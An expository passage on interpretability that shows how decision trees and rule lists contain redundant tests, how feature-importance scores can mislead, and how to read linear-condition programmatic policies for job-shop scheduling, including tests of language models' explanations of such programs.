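Trees trained on data have the same problem, even when the training algorithm searches for a small, accurate tree. Izza and colleagues discuss a published tree from one such algorithm, OSDT (optimal sparse decision trees). The tree uses five squares of a finished tic-tac-toe board to predict whether X has won. Each row below is one path. "Yes" means X holds the square, and a blank means the path does not test it.

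| Centre | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left | Top right | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | | | | | win |
| no | yes | | yes | | win |
| no | yes | | no | yes | win |
| no | yes | | no | no | no win |
| no | no | no | | | no win |
| no | no | yes | yes | | win |
| no | no | yes | no | yes | win |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no win |

The seventh path tests five squares, and X holds only two of them, the bottom right and top right corners. Those two corners are enough for the tree to predict a win, whatever the other three squares contain. The tree predicts a win exactly when X holds the centre, or at least one corner on each diagonal. The two corners lie on different diagonals, so the centre makes no difference here, even though the tree tests it first.

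### Removing the redundant tests

Few trees have such a short summary, but a simple procedure can shorten any path. In Izza and colleagues' version, it goes as follows:

1. Treat every feature that the path does not test as free, which means that it may take any value.
2. Free one of the features on the path as well.
3. Walk through the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At any other test, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
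4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again and keep it. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature on the path.

The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. One attempt per feature is enough, because freeing more features only opens more branches, so a feature that was necessary at one stage can't become unnecessary later.

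A small tree from a textbook shows the procedure at work. It predicts whether someone will read or skip a post in an online discussion:

- If the post is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
- If it is short and a follow-up, the person reads it if the author is known and skips it otherwise.

The tree predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author. If the length can vary, the post could be long and the prediction could become "skips", so the length must stay fixed. The thread can vary, because a short post by a known author gets "reads" whether it starts a new thread or follows up on one. If the author can vary too, the post could be a follow-up by an unknown author, for which the tree predicts "skips", so the author must stay fixed. The prediction therefore follows from the post being short and its author known.

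The tree predicts "skips" for a short follow-up by an unknown author. The length test is the redundant one, because a long post would also lead to "skips". A test can be redundant on one path and necessary on another, so a single case is not enough to rule out a feature for the whole tree.

A path may also test the same numerical feature more than once. Izza and colleagues discuss a published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One path to "yes" requires at most three prior offences, an age of 25 or under, no juvenile crimes, and then at least two prior offences. The two tests on prior offences combine into a range of two to three. The procedure removes the test for juvenile crimes because a defendant of the same age with the same priors would get the same prediction with juvenile crimes. Otherwise, a reader might think that a clean juvenile record had counted against the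 defendant. The range for prior offences is still narrower than necessary. The tree also predicts "yes" for everyone with more than three priors, so being 25 or under with at least two priors is enough. The procedure misses this because it can only keep or free a whole feature, and it must keep prior offences.

The method traverses the tree at most once per feature. An earlier version took 0.06 seconds per tree, on trees that took an average of 70 seconds to train.

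When a tree predicts a number, such as the delay in minutes, few leaves have exactly the same value, so hardly any test would be redundant. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) therefore counts a set of features as sufficient if the output stays within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of five minutes, a test that separates a leaf of 38 minutes from one of 41 might be redundant.

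### Irreducible and smallest sets

A sufficient set of features is not necessarily the smallest, even if none of its features can be dropped. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example with four binary features. If x1 is 1, the tree predicts "yes" exactly when x3 is 1. If x1 is 0, it predicts "yes" exactly when x2 and x4 are both 1. When all four features are 1, the path tests only x1 and x3, and neither can be dropped. But x2, x3 and x4 also guarantee "yes", whatever the value of x1, and none of the three can be dropped. This second set is larger, and no path in the tree tests exactly those features.

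The procedure for finding such sets starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, including those not on the path. The result then depends on the order in which it tries to free the features. Freeing x1 first leads to the set of three, while freeing x2 first leads to the set of two.

Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree. The fixed features must block every path to a different prediction, which means each of those paths must conflict with at least one fixed feature. For the seventh tic-tac-toe path, three other paths lead to "no win". The bottom right corner blocks one, the top right corner blocks another, and either the top left or the top right blocks the third. The choice is easy here because the first two paths have only one possible blocker each. With hundreds of paths and several possible blockers for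 each, the number of combinations can become very large. Finding a smallest set is easier for linear classifiers because it can be done by sorting the possible losses.

### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues counted redundant tests in trees trained on public datasets. They trained some of the trees with Interpretable AI, a commercial tool, which they limited to six tests per path. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of all possible combinations of feature values that fall on paths with a redundant test.

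| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with a redundant test | Share of input combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings (car) | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 25 | 80% | 75% |
| German credit (german) | 13 | 38% | 10% |
| Bank marketing (bank) | 57 | 5% | 12% |
| Handwritten letters (letter) | 64 | 1% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits (pendigits) | 61 | 0% | 0% |

The number of classes probably explains part of the variation. A test is redundant only if every leaf that becomes reachable without it has the same prediction, which is less likely with ten digits or 26 letters than with two outcomes. But the number of classes can't explain all of the variation, because the bank data have only two outcomes and their tree still has few redundant tests.

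The share of paths with redundant tests also depends on the program used to train the tree. The 2020 paper by Izza and colleagues also reports results for ITI, an older program that grew much deeper trees than Interpretable AI. For ITI, the share was 65 per cent on the car data, 46 per cent on the German credit data and 25 per cent on the digits data, where the Interpretable AI tree had no such paths. The average over all the datasets listed was 47 per cent for ITI and 32 per cent for Interpretable AI.

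Algorithms that search for optimal sparse trees can still produce paths with redundant tests. In four published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55 and 75 per cent of paths had a redundant test. The tic-tac-toe tree had the highest share, with redundant tests in six of its eight paths, but those six cover only 37.5 per cent of the input combinations because half of all combinations stop at the first test. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and papers and found redundant tests in every one.

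They argue that a tree without redundant tests is extremely unlikely in practice. But three of the 30 Interpretable AI trees they list have none, although one of those three consists of a single test.

Long paths in deep trees can be shortened considerably. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, a path with 40 tests shrank to five or six features, though some of the reduction must come from merging repeated tests of the same feature. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) manually examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease and found that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one of its longest paths were redundant.

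The shares of input combinations are a poor guide to the cases a model will be used on, because they count every combination equally, including impossible ones. *No silver bullet* instead averaged redundancy over the real cases in each dataset. In the dataset with the most redundancy, about 60 per cent of the tests on a case's path were unnecessary on average for Interpretable AI trees, and more for ITI trees. Most datasets had lower averages, and many contained cases with no redundant tests.

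### Rule lists and their order

A rule list is a chain of conditions, of which the first that holds decides the prediction. Suppose the factory uses this one:

1. If it is a rush order, predict "on time".
2. Otherwise, if more than 40 jobs are waiting, predict "late".
3. Otherwise, if a machine is under repair, predict "late".
4. Otherwise, predict "on time".

Each "otherwise" in the list means that none of the earlier conditions hold, so a rule can't be read on its own. Rule 2 predicts "late" for long queues only if the order is not a rush order, and the list predicts "on time" for a rush order with 50 jobs waiting. Rule 3 applies if a machine is under repair, the order is not a rush order and at most 40 jobs are waiting. Rule 4 states no condition, but it depends on all three features because it applies only when the first three rules don't.

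Some of these hidden conditions are redundant. For an ordinary order during a repair, rule 3 predicts lateness if the queue is short and rule 2 predicts it if the queue is long, so the queue's length doesn't affect the prediction. To explain a prediction, a reader only has to check that no earlier rule with a different prediction applies.

The order of the rules also affects how important each one looks. Suppose that among 100 ordinary orders, 30 arrive when the queue is long and 30 arrive during a repair, including 20 that arrive under both conditions. Rule 2, the queue rule, then decides 30 cases, and rule 3, the repair rule, decides only 10. Swapping them reverses these counts but changes no predictions, because both rules predict the same outcome. Rules 1 and 2 predict different outcomes, so swapping them would change the prediction for rush orders with a long queue.

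Longer lists are hard to read correctly even for a careful person. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this example with six binary features:

1. If x1 and x3, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if x2 and x4 and x6, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if x3 but not x1, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if x4 and x6, predict 0.
5. Otherwise, if neither x1 nor x3, predict 1.
6. Otherwise, if x6, predict 0.
7. Otherwise, predict 1.

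When x2, x4 and x6 are 1 and the rest are 0, rule 2 applies and the prediction is 0. The three features in rule 2 do not guarantee this prediction, because rule 1 would apply instead if x1 and x3 were both 1. Fixing x3 at 0 prevents that and makes x2 redundant, since rule 4 would give the same prediction without it. So x3, x4 and x6 form a sufficient set, even though rule 2 includes x2 and not x3.

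The reader could instead have blocked rule 1 by fixing x1 at 0. In that case x2 is necessary, because if x2 were 0 and x3 were 1, rule 3 would apply and the prediction would be 1. The sufficient set then has four features, and none can be dropped. To choose well between x1 and x3, a reader has to look at the rules after the one that applied as well as those before it.

This makes rule lists harder to analyse than trees. Each path to a different prediction in a tree lists all its conditions, so a program can check the paths one at a time. To reach a late rule in a list, a case has to fail every earlier one, and a rule with three conditions can fail in three ways. With 20 such rules, there are up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of failures. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change of inputs could alter a list's prediction is NP-complete. Finding one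 irreducible sufficient set is also hard in general, although their software took a small fraction of a second per case on the lists they tested.

*No silver bullet* also measured redundancy in rule lists trained with CN2, a standard algorithm. In the worst dataset, about half the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary. This figure may overstate the redundancy in a human reader's explanation, because the paper's explanations included the conditions of the rule that applied plus one failed condition from every earlier rule, even those with the same prediction. A careful reader of the factory's list would leave some of those out.

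Rules in an unordered set still depend on one another. Two rules with different predictions may apply to the same case, or no rule may apply. The model then needs a way to break ties or a default prediction, which a reader who looks at only one rule will miss.

### Shortcuts for ranking features

Sufficient sets explain single predictions. To judge a feature's importance in the whole tree, people often look at how close it is to the root or how often it appears. The tic-tac-toe tree is a good test of both shortcuts because the four corners affect its predictions in exactly the same way. The two corners on each diagonal are interchangeable, and so are the two diagonals.

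Ranking the four corners by nearness to the root puts the top left first and the top right last, since the tree tests the top left second and the top right last. Counting appearances reverses this, because the top right appears twice and the top left once. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, changing any one corner changes the prediction in 6 of them. The corners' positions differ only because of the order in which the algorithm happened to place them, and swapping their labels would give another tree of the same size with the same predictions.

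The root is a reasonable guide to influence in some trees. Here, changing the centre alters the prediction in 14 of the 32 combinations, so the first feature is the most influential overall, although it is redundant on four of the seven paths where X does not hold the centre. But in the alarm for ten machines, every machine has the same influence, so the one at the root is no more influential than the others.

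Much of the software for trees reports a third score, impurity importance. The impurity of a group of cases measures how mixed their outcomes are. With two outcomes, a common version is

impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cases with one of the outcomes. It is 0 if all the cases have the same outcome and 0.5 if they are evenly split. A feature's importance is then

importance = sum over its tests of [share of training cases that reach the test × (impurity before − average impurity after)]

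where the average weights each branch by its share of the cases.

An alarm sounds when either of two machines has a fault, and each machine independently has a fault half the time. The alarm sounds in three quarters of cases, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. The tree tests machine 1 first. Cases where machine 1 has a fault all lead to the alarm and have an impurity of 0, while the rest are evenly split and have an impurity of 0.5. The average is 0.25, so machine 1 scores 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. Half the cases go on to the test of machine 2, which reduces their impurity from 0.5 to 0, so machine 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

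Machine 2 therefore looks twice as important as machine 1, although the alarm depends on both in the same way. A tree that tested machine 2 first would make the same predictions but reverse the scores. Permutation importance avoids this problem because shuffling either machine's column raises the error rate by 25 percentage points in either tree.

A reader also cannot work out impurity importance from the tests and predictions alone, because it depends on how many training cases of each class reached each test. If machine 1 had a fault 90 per cent of the time, the scores for the same tree would be 0.045 and 0.05. Software often stores the counts with the tree, but a diagram in a paper may omit them.

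Impurity importance also favours features with many different values. The training algorithm can split a group on a yes-or-no feature in only one way, but it can split 100 cases at 99 thresholds on a numeric feature that has a different value for each case. Because the algorithm picks the best of these splits, a useless numeric feature can look good by luck.

Four orders are enough to show the effect. Suppose two of them were late, and an analyst adds two useless features: a label that marks two orders at random, and an order number from 1 to 4 assigned at random. The label separates the late orders perfectly one time in three, which lowers the impurity by 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average reduction is 0.17. The best single threshold on the order number lowers the impurity by 0.28 on average. If the tree can keep splitting on the order number, it always removes the full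 0.5, because enough thresholds will isolate every order.

The order number's impurity score shows how much it helped to fit the training data. The number has no connection with lateness in new orders, so shuffling it there would not raise the error on average. An analyst who has only impurity scores should be suspicious of a high rank for an identifier, a date or a category with hundreds of values, and check it with permutation importance on held-out cases.

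### Do readable models need explaining?

Based on these results, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev propose calling a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. Trees and rule lists often fail this standard, so the researchers argue that even these models need software to explain their predictions, as less readable models do. In their view, the real advantage of trees and lists is that software can compute exact explanations for them quickly.

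The argument is persuasive for the tree with 19 tests on a path, because a doctor who has to consider ten irrelevant test results may overlook the ones that matter. It is weaker for small trees, because a path with redundant tests still guarantees the prediction. It is a mistake to treat every test on the path as a reason for the prediction, but someone who knows this can run the removal procedure by hand on a tree as small as the one for online posts.

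A shorter explanation can be harder to check. Anyone can confirm the seventh tic-tac-toe path by following five branches. To confirm that two corners are enough, a reader must consider all eight possibilities for the other squares, find the rule about diagonals, or trust the software. The experiments measured the length of explanations, not how well people understood them. Post-hoc scores are not a safe replacement for the path either, since Marques-Silva presents a small tree on which SHAP misranks the features.

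A test that is redundant for the predicted class may still affect the confidence of the prediction. Izza and colleagues discuss a tree that predicts whether people will play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the overcast sky alone guarantees the prediction "play", so the humidity test is redundant. But the leaf for normal humidity has a confidence of 83.3 per cent, and the leaf for humid, overcast days has a different confidence. Someone who uses the probability, for example to decide whether to book a court, has a reason to keep the test.

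By default, the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Suppose a tree first tests whether a machine is type B and predicts "late" if it is. Otherwise, it tests whether the machine is type A and predicts "on time" if it is and "late" if it isn't. For a type A machine, the removal procedure keeps both tests, because an input marked as both A and B would lead to "late". No machine is both, so in practice being type A is enough to guarantee "on time".

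Ruling out impossible inputs can only increase the number of redundant tests on a path, because a test that is unnecessary for all combinations of feature values is also unnecessary for the possible ones. It also affects the supposedly minimal explanations, which may contain features that are necessary only because of impossible cases. Izza and colleagues show how to add constraints such as "a type A machine is not type B" to the calculation, which remains fast for simple rules like this one.

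Explanations that rely on constraints between features can, like conditional Shapley values, credit a feature that the model does not use. If the number of pallets exceeds 50 exactly when more than 40 jobs are waiting, then the pallet count can guarantee a prediction in a tree that tests only the number of waiting jobs. This guarantee holds only as long as the constraint does. If the factory starts storing its pallets elsewhere, the tree will make the same predictions from the queue as before, but the explanation based on pallets will be wrong.

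## Reading a program whose conditions are linear formulas

A decision tree usually compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Some programs instead test a weighted sum of several features, so a reader has to interpret the coefficients and the order of the conditions together. Many of these programs come from programmatic reinforcement learning, where a computer searches for a policy by trying short programs and keeping those that earn the most reward. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a simulated racing car. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) describes the hope that short programs will be easier to read and verify than neural networks and will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

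ProRL, the job-shop method of Hu and colleagues, searches at two levels. It makes random changes to the program's structure, and for each structure it sets the coefficients by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next numbers to try. The only feedback is the makespan, the time at which the last operation ends. This is one of the programs it found:

1. If 1.00 + 0.79 × LD − 0.84 × AM + 1.20 × AO − 0.84 × JD − 1.84 × ST > 0, use MWR.
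2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 × LD + 1.66 × AM + 1.35 × AO − 1.98 × JD + 1.46 × ST > 0, use LOR.
3. Otherwise, use SPT.

MWR (most work remaining) selects the job with the most processing time left, LOR (least operations remaining) selects the job with the fewest operations left, and SPT (shortest processing time) selects the job whose next operation is shortest. All five features lie between 0 and 1.

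| Feature | Name in the paper | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| LD | Machine load balance | (largest machine load − smallest) / largest |
| AM | Available machine ratio | free machines / all machines |
| AO | Available operation ratio | available operations / operations |
| JD | Job remaining time balance | (most work left in any job − least) / most |
| ST | Shortest operation remaining time balance | (longest unscheduled operation − shortest) / longest |

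The word "balance" in three of the names is misleading, because LD, JD and ST are 0 when everything is perfectly even and rise towards 1 as it becomes less even.

Hu and colleagues read the first condition as choosing MWR when many operations are available and operation times vary little, which matches the signs of the AO and ST coefficients. They add that when operation times vary a lot, favouring the jobs with the most work left could tie up machines with long operations. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis about scheduling, but it isn't part of the program. ProRL kept these numbers because they gave a short makespan.

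The search also tried few combinations of values for this program's 12 numbers, since the published settings allow 10 starting points and 20 rounds of optimisation for each structure. The values, or even the signs, of some of the smaller coefficients may therefore be due to chance. Hu and colleagues trained ProRL on each problem with three random seeds, but they do not report which readings hold for all three programs.

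### Tracing a decision

Suppose all five features are 0.5. The first score is

1.00 + 0.395 − 0.42 + 0.60 − 0.42 − 0.92 = 0.235

which is above zero, so the program uses MWR and never computes the second score. If ST rises to 0.7, the first score falls by 1.84 × 0.2 to −0.133. The program moves on to the second condition, which scores 0.307, and uses LOR. If JD then rises to 0.9, the scores are −0.469 and −0.485, and the program uses SPT.

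From the starting point, changing any one feature far enough could also overturn the choice of MWR. The change needed is the score, 0.235, divided by the absolute value of that feature's coefficient.

| Feature | Coefficient in the first condition | Change that ends MWR | Rule used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD | 0.79 | −0.30 | LOR |
| AM | −0.84 | +0.28 | LOR |
| AO | 1.20 | −0.20 | SPT |
| JD | −0.84 | +0.28 | SPT |
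| ST | −1.84 | +0.13 | LOR |

AM and JD have the same coefficient in the first condition, so each must change by the same amount to change its outcome. They lead to different rules, however, because their coefficients in the second condition have opposite signs. A list of coefficients for the first condition alone would make the two features look interchangeable.

### Coefficients in different conditions have no common scale

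Adding up the sizes of a feature's coefficients does not reliably measure its importance. A condition only checks whether its score is above zero, so multiplying all six numbers in it by 10 changes no decision, but it can change the ranking of features. With the original coefficients, ST comes first with 1.84 + 1.46 = 3.30, ahead of JD with 2.82. Multiplying the second condition by 10 puts JD first with 20.6, followed by AM with 17.4 and ST with 16.4. Training does not fix the scale either, since the makespan depends only on which rules the program uses.

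Within one condition, the ratios between coefficients are meaningful. An analyst could divide the coefficients in each condition by the largest one and then add the results, but this would give the two conditions equal weight even if one decided nearly every case. For the same reason, a first score of 0.235 does not indicate a weaker or stronger preference than a second score of 0.307.

Other linear policies have a different ambiguity. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a policy for a car that must build up speed to climb out of a valley. A formula gives each of the three actions a score, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Adding the same amount to a feature's coefficient in all three formulas would not change the car's behaviour, although multiplying one formula by 10 would.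 The coefficients for the car's position are 0.969, −0.205 and −0.763. Adding 0.763 to each gives 1.732, 0.558 and 0, which leads to the same actions, so the zero in the third formula does not mean that position has no influence on whether the car takes the third action.

### Some conditions may rarely matter

The second condition affects the choice only when the first one fails. If the five features were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first condition would hold in about 62 per cent of states, leaving 38 per cent for the second. In a real factory the shares could be very different. If AM and JD never exceeded 0.3 and ST never exceeded 0.2, the first score would always be at least 1.00 − 0.252 − 0.252 − 0.368 = 0.128. The program would then always choose MWR, and the coefficients in its second condition would have no influence.

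The order of the conditions can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. AO has a coefficient of +1.35 in the condition for LOR, so having more available operations helps satisfy that condition, but it can also satisfy the first condition, which selects MWR. With ST at 0.7 and the other features at 0.5, the program uses SPT when AO is below 0.27, LOR when it is between 0.27 and 0.61, and MWR when it is above 0.61.

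### Features that hardly vary, or vary together

In any linear formula, a feature's typical effect is its coefficient multiplied by its typical variation. If ST had a standard deviation of 0.02 and AO one of 0.25, their typical effects on the first score would be 0.037 and 0.30. AO would have about eight times the effect of ST despite its smaller coefficient.

Judging by the formulas, ST may vary little for much of a run. Take the example of a shop with 20 jobs and 15 machines, the size of some of the benchmark problems, where the 300 operations take between 1 and 99 minutes. ST depends only on the longest and shortest unscheduled operations, so it starts at 98/99 = 0.99. It can still be 0.90 after every operation shorter than 10 minutes has been scheduled. For most of the run, the ST term would subtract between 1.6 and 1.8 from the first score.

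AO would not vary much at first either. A job's operations must run in a fixed order, so each job has at most one operation ready to start. At the beginning, that is at most 20 of the 300 operations, so AO is at most 0.067 and adds no more than 0.08 to the first score. With ST at 0.99, the score could be positive only if LD exceeded 0.94, even with no machine free and equal work left in every job. In this shop, the program would hardly ever use MWR early in the run, although MWR comes first in the text and the published interpretation is mostly about it. The shop is invented and the code may compute the features differently, but records of the states in a single run would be enough to check this.

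The printed formula for LD raises another doubt because it counts only the shortest operation on each machine as that machine's load and, unlike the formulas for JD and ST, includes operations that the program has already scheduled. If the code follows this formula, LD stays constant throughout a run. LD could then help explain why the program behaves differently on two problems, but not why it switches rules partway through one.

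The features also can't change independently, because LD, JD and ST all depend on the same processing times. Suppose two jobs remain. Job A needs operations of 8 and 6 minutes, and job B needs 2 and then 8. ST is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 and JD is (14 − 10)/14 = 0.29. Scheduling B's 2-minute operation lowers ST to 0.25 and raises JD to 0.43. The drop in ST adds 0.92 to the first score, and the rise in JD subtracts 0.12. Scheduling the operation also occupies a machine, which affects AM. The distances in the earlier table are correct for the formula, but each assumes that only one feature changes, so they may describe states that no schedule would produce.

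### A policy affects its own inputs

A scheduling policy affects the states it will face next, whereas a credit model doesn't change an applicant's income. SPT clears short operations first, which tends to lower ST. MWR evens out the work left in the jobs, which tends to lower JD, whereas LOR can raise JD by finishing some jobs while others wait. Replacing LOR with another rule in the second line would leave the first condition's coefficients unchanged, but its features might vary over different ranges and the condition might hold more or less often.

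This matters for post-hoc attribution too, since a Shapley value requires reference values for the missing features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) takes them from the states the policy visits, in proportion to how often it visits them. Its example is a self-driving car that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and at the second it points left and gives 2 miles. The car turns right and then left.

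Suppose the car's program follows only the arrow. A direct reading gives the distance no importance. But the arrow and the distance always go together in the two states the car visits, so conditional replacement gives each a Shapley value of 0.25 for the right turn at the first junction. As in ordinary models, conditional replacement gives importance to a feature the program doesn't use. Here, though, the correlation comes partly from the car's own route, and a policy that took other roads could break it.

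Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditional replacement, because independent replacement can produce impossible states, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. They say the choice may depend on the user.

### Influence on the action and influence on the result

The same example shows that a feature can determine an action without affecting the expected score. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The car loses 1 point per action and gains 10 on arrival, so its expected score is 8 whichever way it turns. The arrow therefore gets all the credit for the turn of a car that follows it, but none for the car's expected score. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Following the arrow earns 9 points and turning at random earns 4 on average, so the arrow contributes 5 points.

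*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warned that Shapley values for a policy explain its decisions but not its performance. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, also keeps scores for decisions separate from scores for performance.

ProRL has an extra step between the features and the result. The features determine a dispatching rule, the rule determines a job, and the sequence of jobs determines the makespan. The coefficients describe only the first of these steps, and a feature's influence can disappear at either of the later two. If only one job is waiting for a free machine, MWR, LOR and SPT all choose it, so changing the rule makes no difference. Even if the rules choose different jobs, the last operation may still end at the same time.

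Verma and colleagues' racing programs provide some evidence of how large the gap can be. The program that controls the accelerator receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two, engine speed and the car's position across the track. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. Position decides which branch runs, so it looks important. But the two branches are identical except for the target, and the formula shows that switching targets changes the output by only

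3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.16

where 3.97 multiplies the current gap from the target and 0.01 multiplies the sum of the last five gaps. The formula also multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79, so a change of 0.0033 between two readings has about the same effect as the whole condition.

The lap times fit this reading. Verma and colleagues also searched for programs without conditions. On the easier of two tracks, the best of these took 61.60 seconds per lap, compared with 61.56 for the best program that could include conditions. On the harder track, the difference was about 6 seconds in 160. The comparison shows that conditions added little on the easier track, but it does not show exactly what this condition contributed, because the programs were trained separately.

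### What each check requires

Hu and colleagues claim that a person can analyse feature importance without running the policy again, but this is true only for some questions.

| Question | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Does a condition use the feature, and in which direction? | Program text |
| Can a condition ever hold, given limits on the features? | Program text and the limits |
| How far must a feature move to change the rule in one state? | Program text and that state |
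| How often does the program reach each condition? | Recorded states |
| How much do the features vary, and which vary together? | Recorded states |
| How often would a typical change in a feature change the rule? | Recorded states |
| Would the makespan get worse without the feature? | New runs |
| Which states would occur under an edited program? | New runs |

Some guarantees about the program's behavior follow from its text alone. If every unscheduled operation is equally long and every job has equal work left, ST and JD are both 0 and the first score is at least 0.16, so the program uses MWR whatever the values of the other three features. Verma and colleagues used software to prove similar guarantees. They showed, for example, that if engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the accelerator's setting changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

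For the middle group of questions, an analyst can put recorded or altered feature values into the formulas without scheduling anything. The records must come from runs of the finished program, because most of the thousands of runs in ProRL's training are of other candidate programs, which may have visited different states.

Avoiding new runs saves little time here. Training with 10,000 runs took an average of 1,322 seconds with 12 runs in parallel, or about 0.13 seconds per run. The program has ten feature terms, five in each condition. An analyst could delete them one at a time, rerun the program on a benchmark problem, and measure each term's effect on the makespan within seconds. Answering some questions by reading the program is more useful in a working factory, where a bad schedule costs money.

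### How researchers have checked other readable policies

Hu and colleagues did not report any such test of importance. Their "policy verification example" is a t-SNE plot of 20,000 uniformly sampled state-action pairs. t-SNE draws points with many features in two dimensions, keeping similar points close together. States that lead to the same rule form clusters, which they take as evidence that the program's regions are meaningful rather than arbitrary. But any program with this structure, even one with random coefficients, divides the states into at most three connected regions with flat boundaries. The plot also does not show which regions the program visits, because the sampled states do not come from a schedule.

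Verma and colleagues came closer to a real test by making the engine-speed and position sensors fail at random during races. On the easier track, the car drove 1,976 metres before crashing when the failure probability was 50 per cent, and 200 metres when it was 90 per cent. Under the same conditions, a neural network crashed within 21 metres. They chose these two sensors because they already knew the programs depended on them, so the experiment confirms the reading. But they tested both sensors together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed, and position may matter mainly for steering, which has its own program.

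A simpler but weaker method, common for policies that come from genetic programming, is to count how often each feature appears. Genetic programming breeds formulas by mutating and recombining the best ones. *Learning Traffic Signal Control via Genetic Programming* (2024) found that the numbers of vehicles waiting in the two incoming lanes appeared most often in its best rules for traffic lights, and concluded that incoming lanes matter more than outgoing ones. That is plausible, but *Efficient Policy Learning with Hybrid Evaluation-Based Genetic Programming* (2026), which evolves schedules for satellites, warns that such counts are imprecise, since an expression like X − X adds two appearances of X without affecting the output. The paper still uses counts as a partial indication of which features the algorithm tends to select.

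This kind of clutter occurs in practice. Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) print several evolved rules for job shops in *EvoSpeak*. One contains MWT + (NIQ − MWT), where MWT is a machine's waiting time and NIQ is the number of operations in its queue. The expression equals NIQ, so MWT has no effect on it. Another rule multiplies the smaller of two features by NIQ − NIQ, which is always zero. Like a redundant test in a tree, such a term can mislead anyone who assumes that every part of the program has a purpose.

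In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) simplify readable policies with a method that could also test feature importance. They make an edit, run the policy again, and keep the edit only if the policy passes a non-inferiority test, which checks that performance has not fallen by more than an acceptable margin. If a policy passes after every condition that tests a feature is removed, its results did not depend much on that feature, whatever the feature's coefficient was.

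### Language models as readers of programs

Hu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program. Their prompt described job-shop scheduling, defined the features and rules, and asked how the policy behaves overall, how important its features are, and how each condition is connected to its rule. For MWR, the model listed AO as a strong positive influence and ST as a strong negative one. For LOR, it listed AM as strongly positive and JD as strongly negative. Hu and colleagues conclude that a language model can determine the importance of the features in the conditions.

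The signs are right, but these are just the two largest coefficients in each condition. The model had no records of how the features vary or how often the program reaches the second condition, so it could not have done much better. Its summary also describes MWR as the choice when many operations are available and "resources are balanced", which is probably a mistake. If "resources" means machines, "balanced" is backwards, because LD rises as machine loads become less even and has a positive coefficient in the condition for MWR.

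Hu and colleagues suggest a faithfulness check for such explanations: each must mention only features in the program and match the signs of their coefficients. They do not report applying it. The check would probably have caught the mistake about balance. It would also have caught an error in *EvoSpeak*, where ChatGPT said that one routing rule uses slack, the spare time before a job is due, although the rule as printed contains neither slack nor a due date. But the check does not test importance. An explanation that called LD the most important feature for MWR and ST the least important would pass as long as it gave both signs correctly.

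*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes a more demanding standard. An explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This standard would be easy to apply to ProRL because anyone can compute the correct answers from the formulas. For example, the program uses LOR when ST is 0.7 and the other features are 0.5. If LD rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the first score becomes 0.025 and the program switches to MWR. Someone who relied on the summary would expect less balanced machines to make MWR less likely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that people can easily compare an explanation with a white-box model's known logic, but automating the comparison is still difficult.

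Bashir, Bowling and Lelis automated a related test with GPT-4 in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023). They used 20 programs, each a policy for a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. One copy of GPT-4 explained each program in plain language, without going through it line by line. A second copy tried to rebuild the program from the explanation. The researchers then compared how the original and rebuilt programs behaved, keeping the best of five attempts for each.

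The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in 94.5 per cent of states. Bashir and colleagues then added lines that didn't affect the programs' behaviour. With 10 extra lines, agreement fell to 86.6 per cent, and with 23 it fell to 73.2 per cent, about the same as for another program picked at random from the set. Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment shows that seeing all of a program isn't always enough to tell which parts matter.

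The results also depended on what the researchers measured. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs matched the originals' wins, draws and losses in only 49 per cent of games. Bashir and colleagues explain that most actions in the game involve workers collecting resources, so two policies can agree on most actions and still follow very different strategies.

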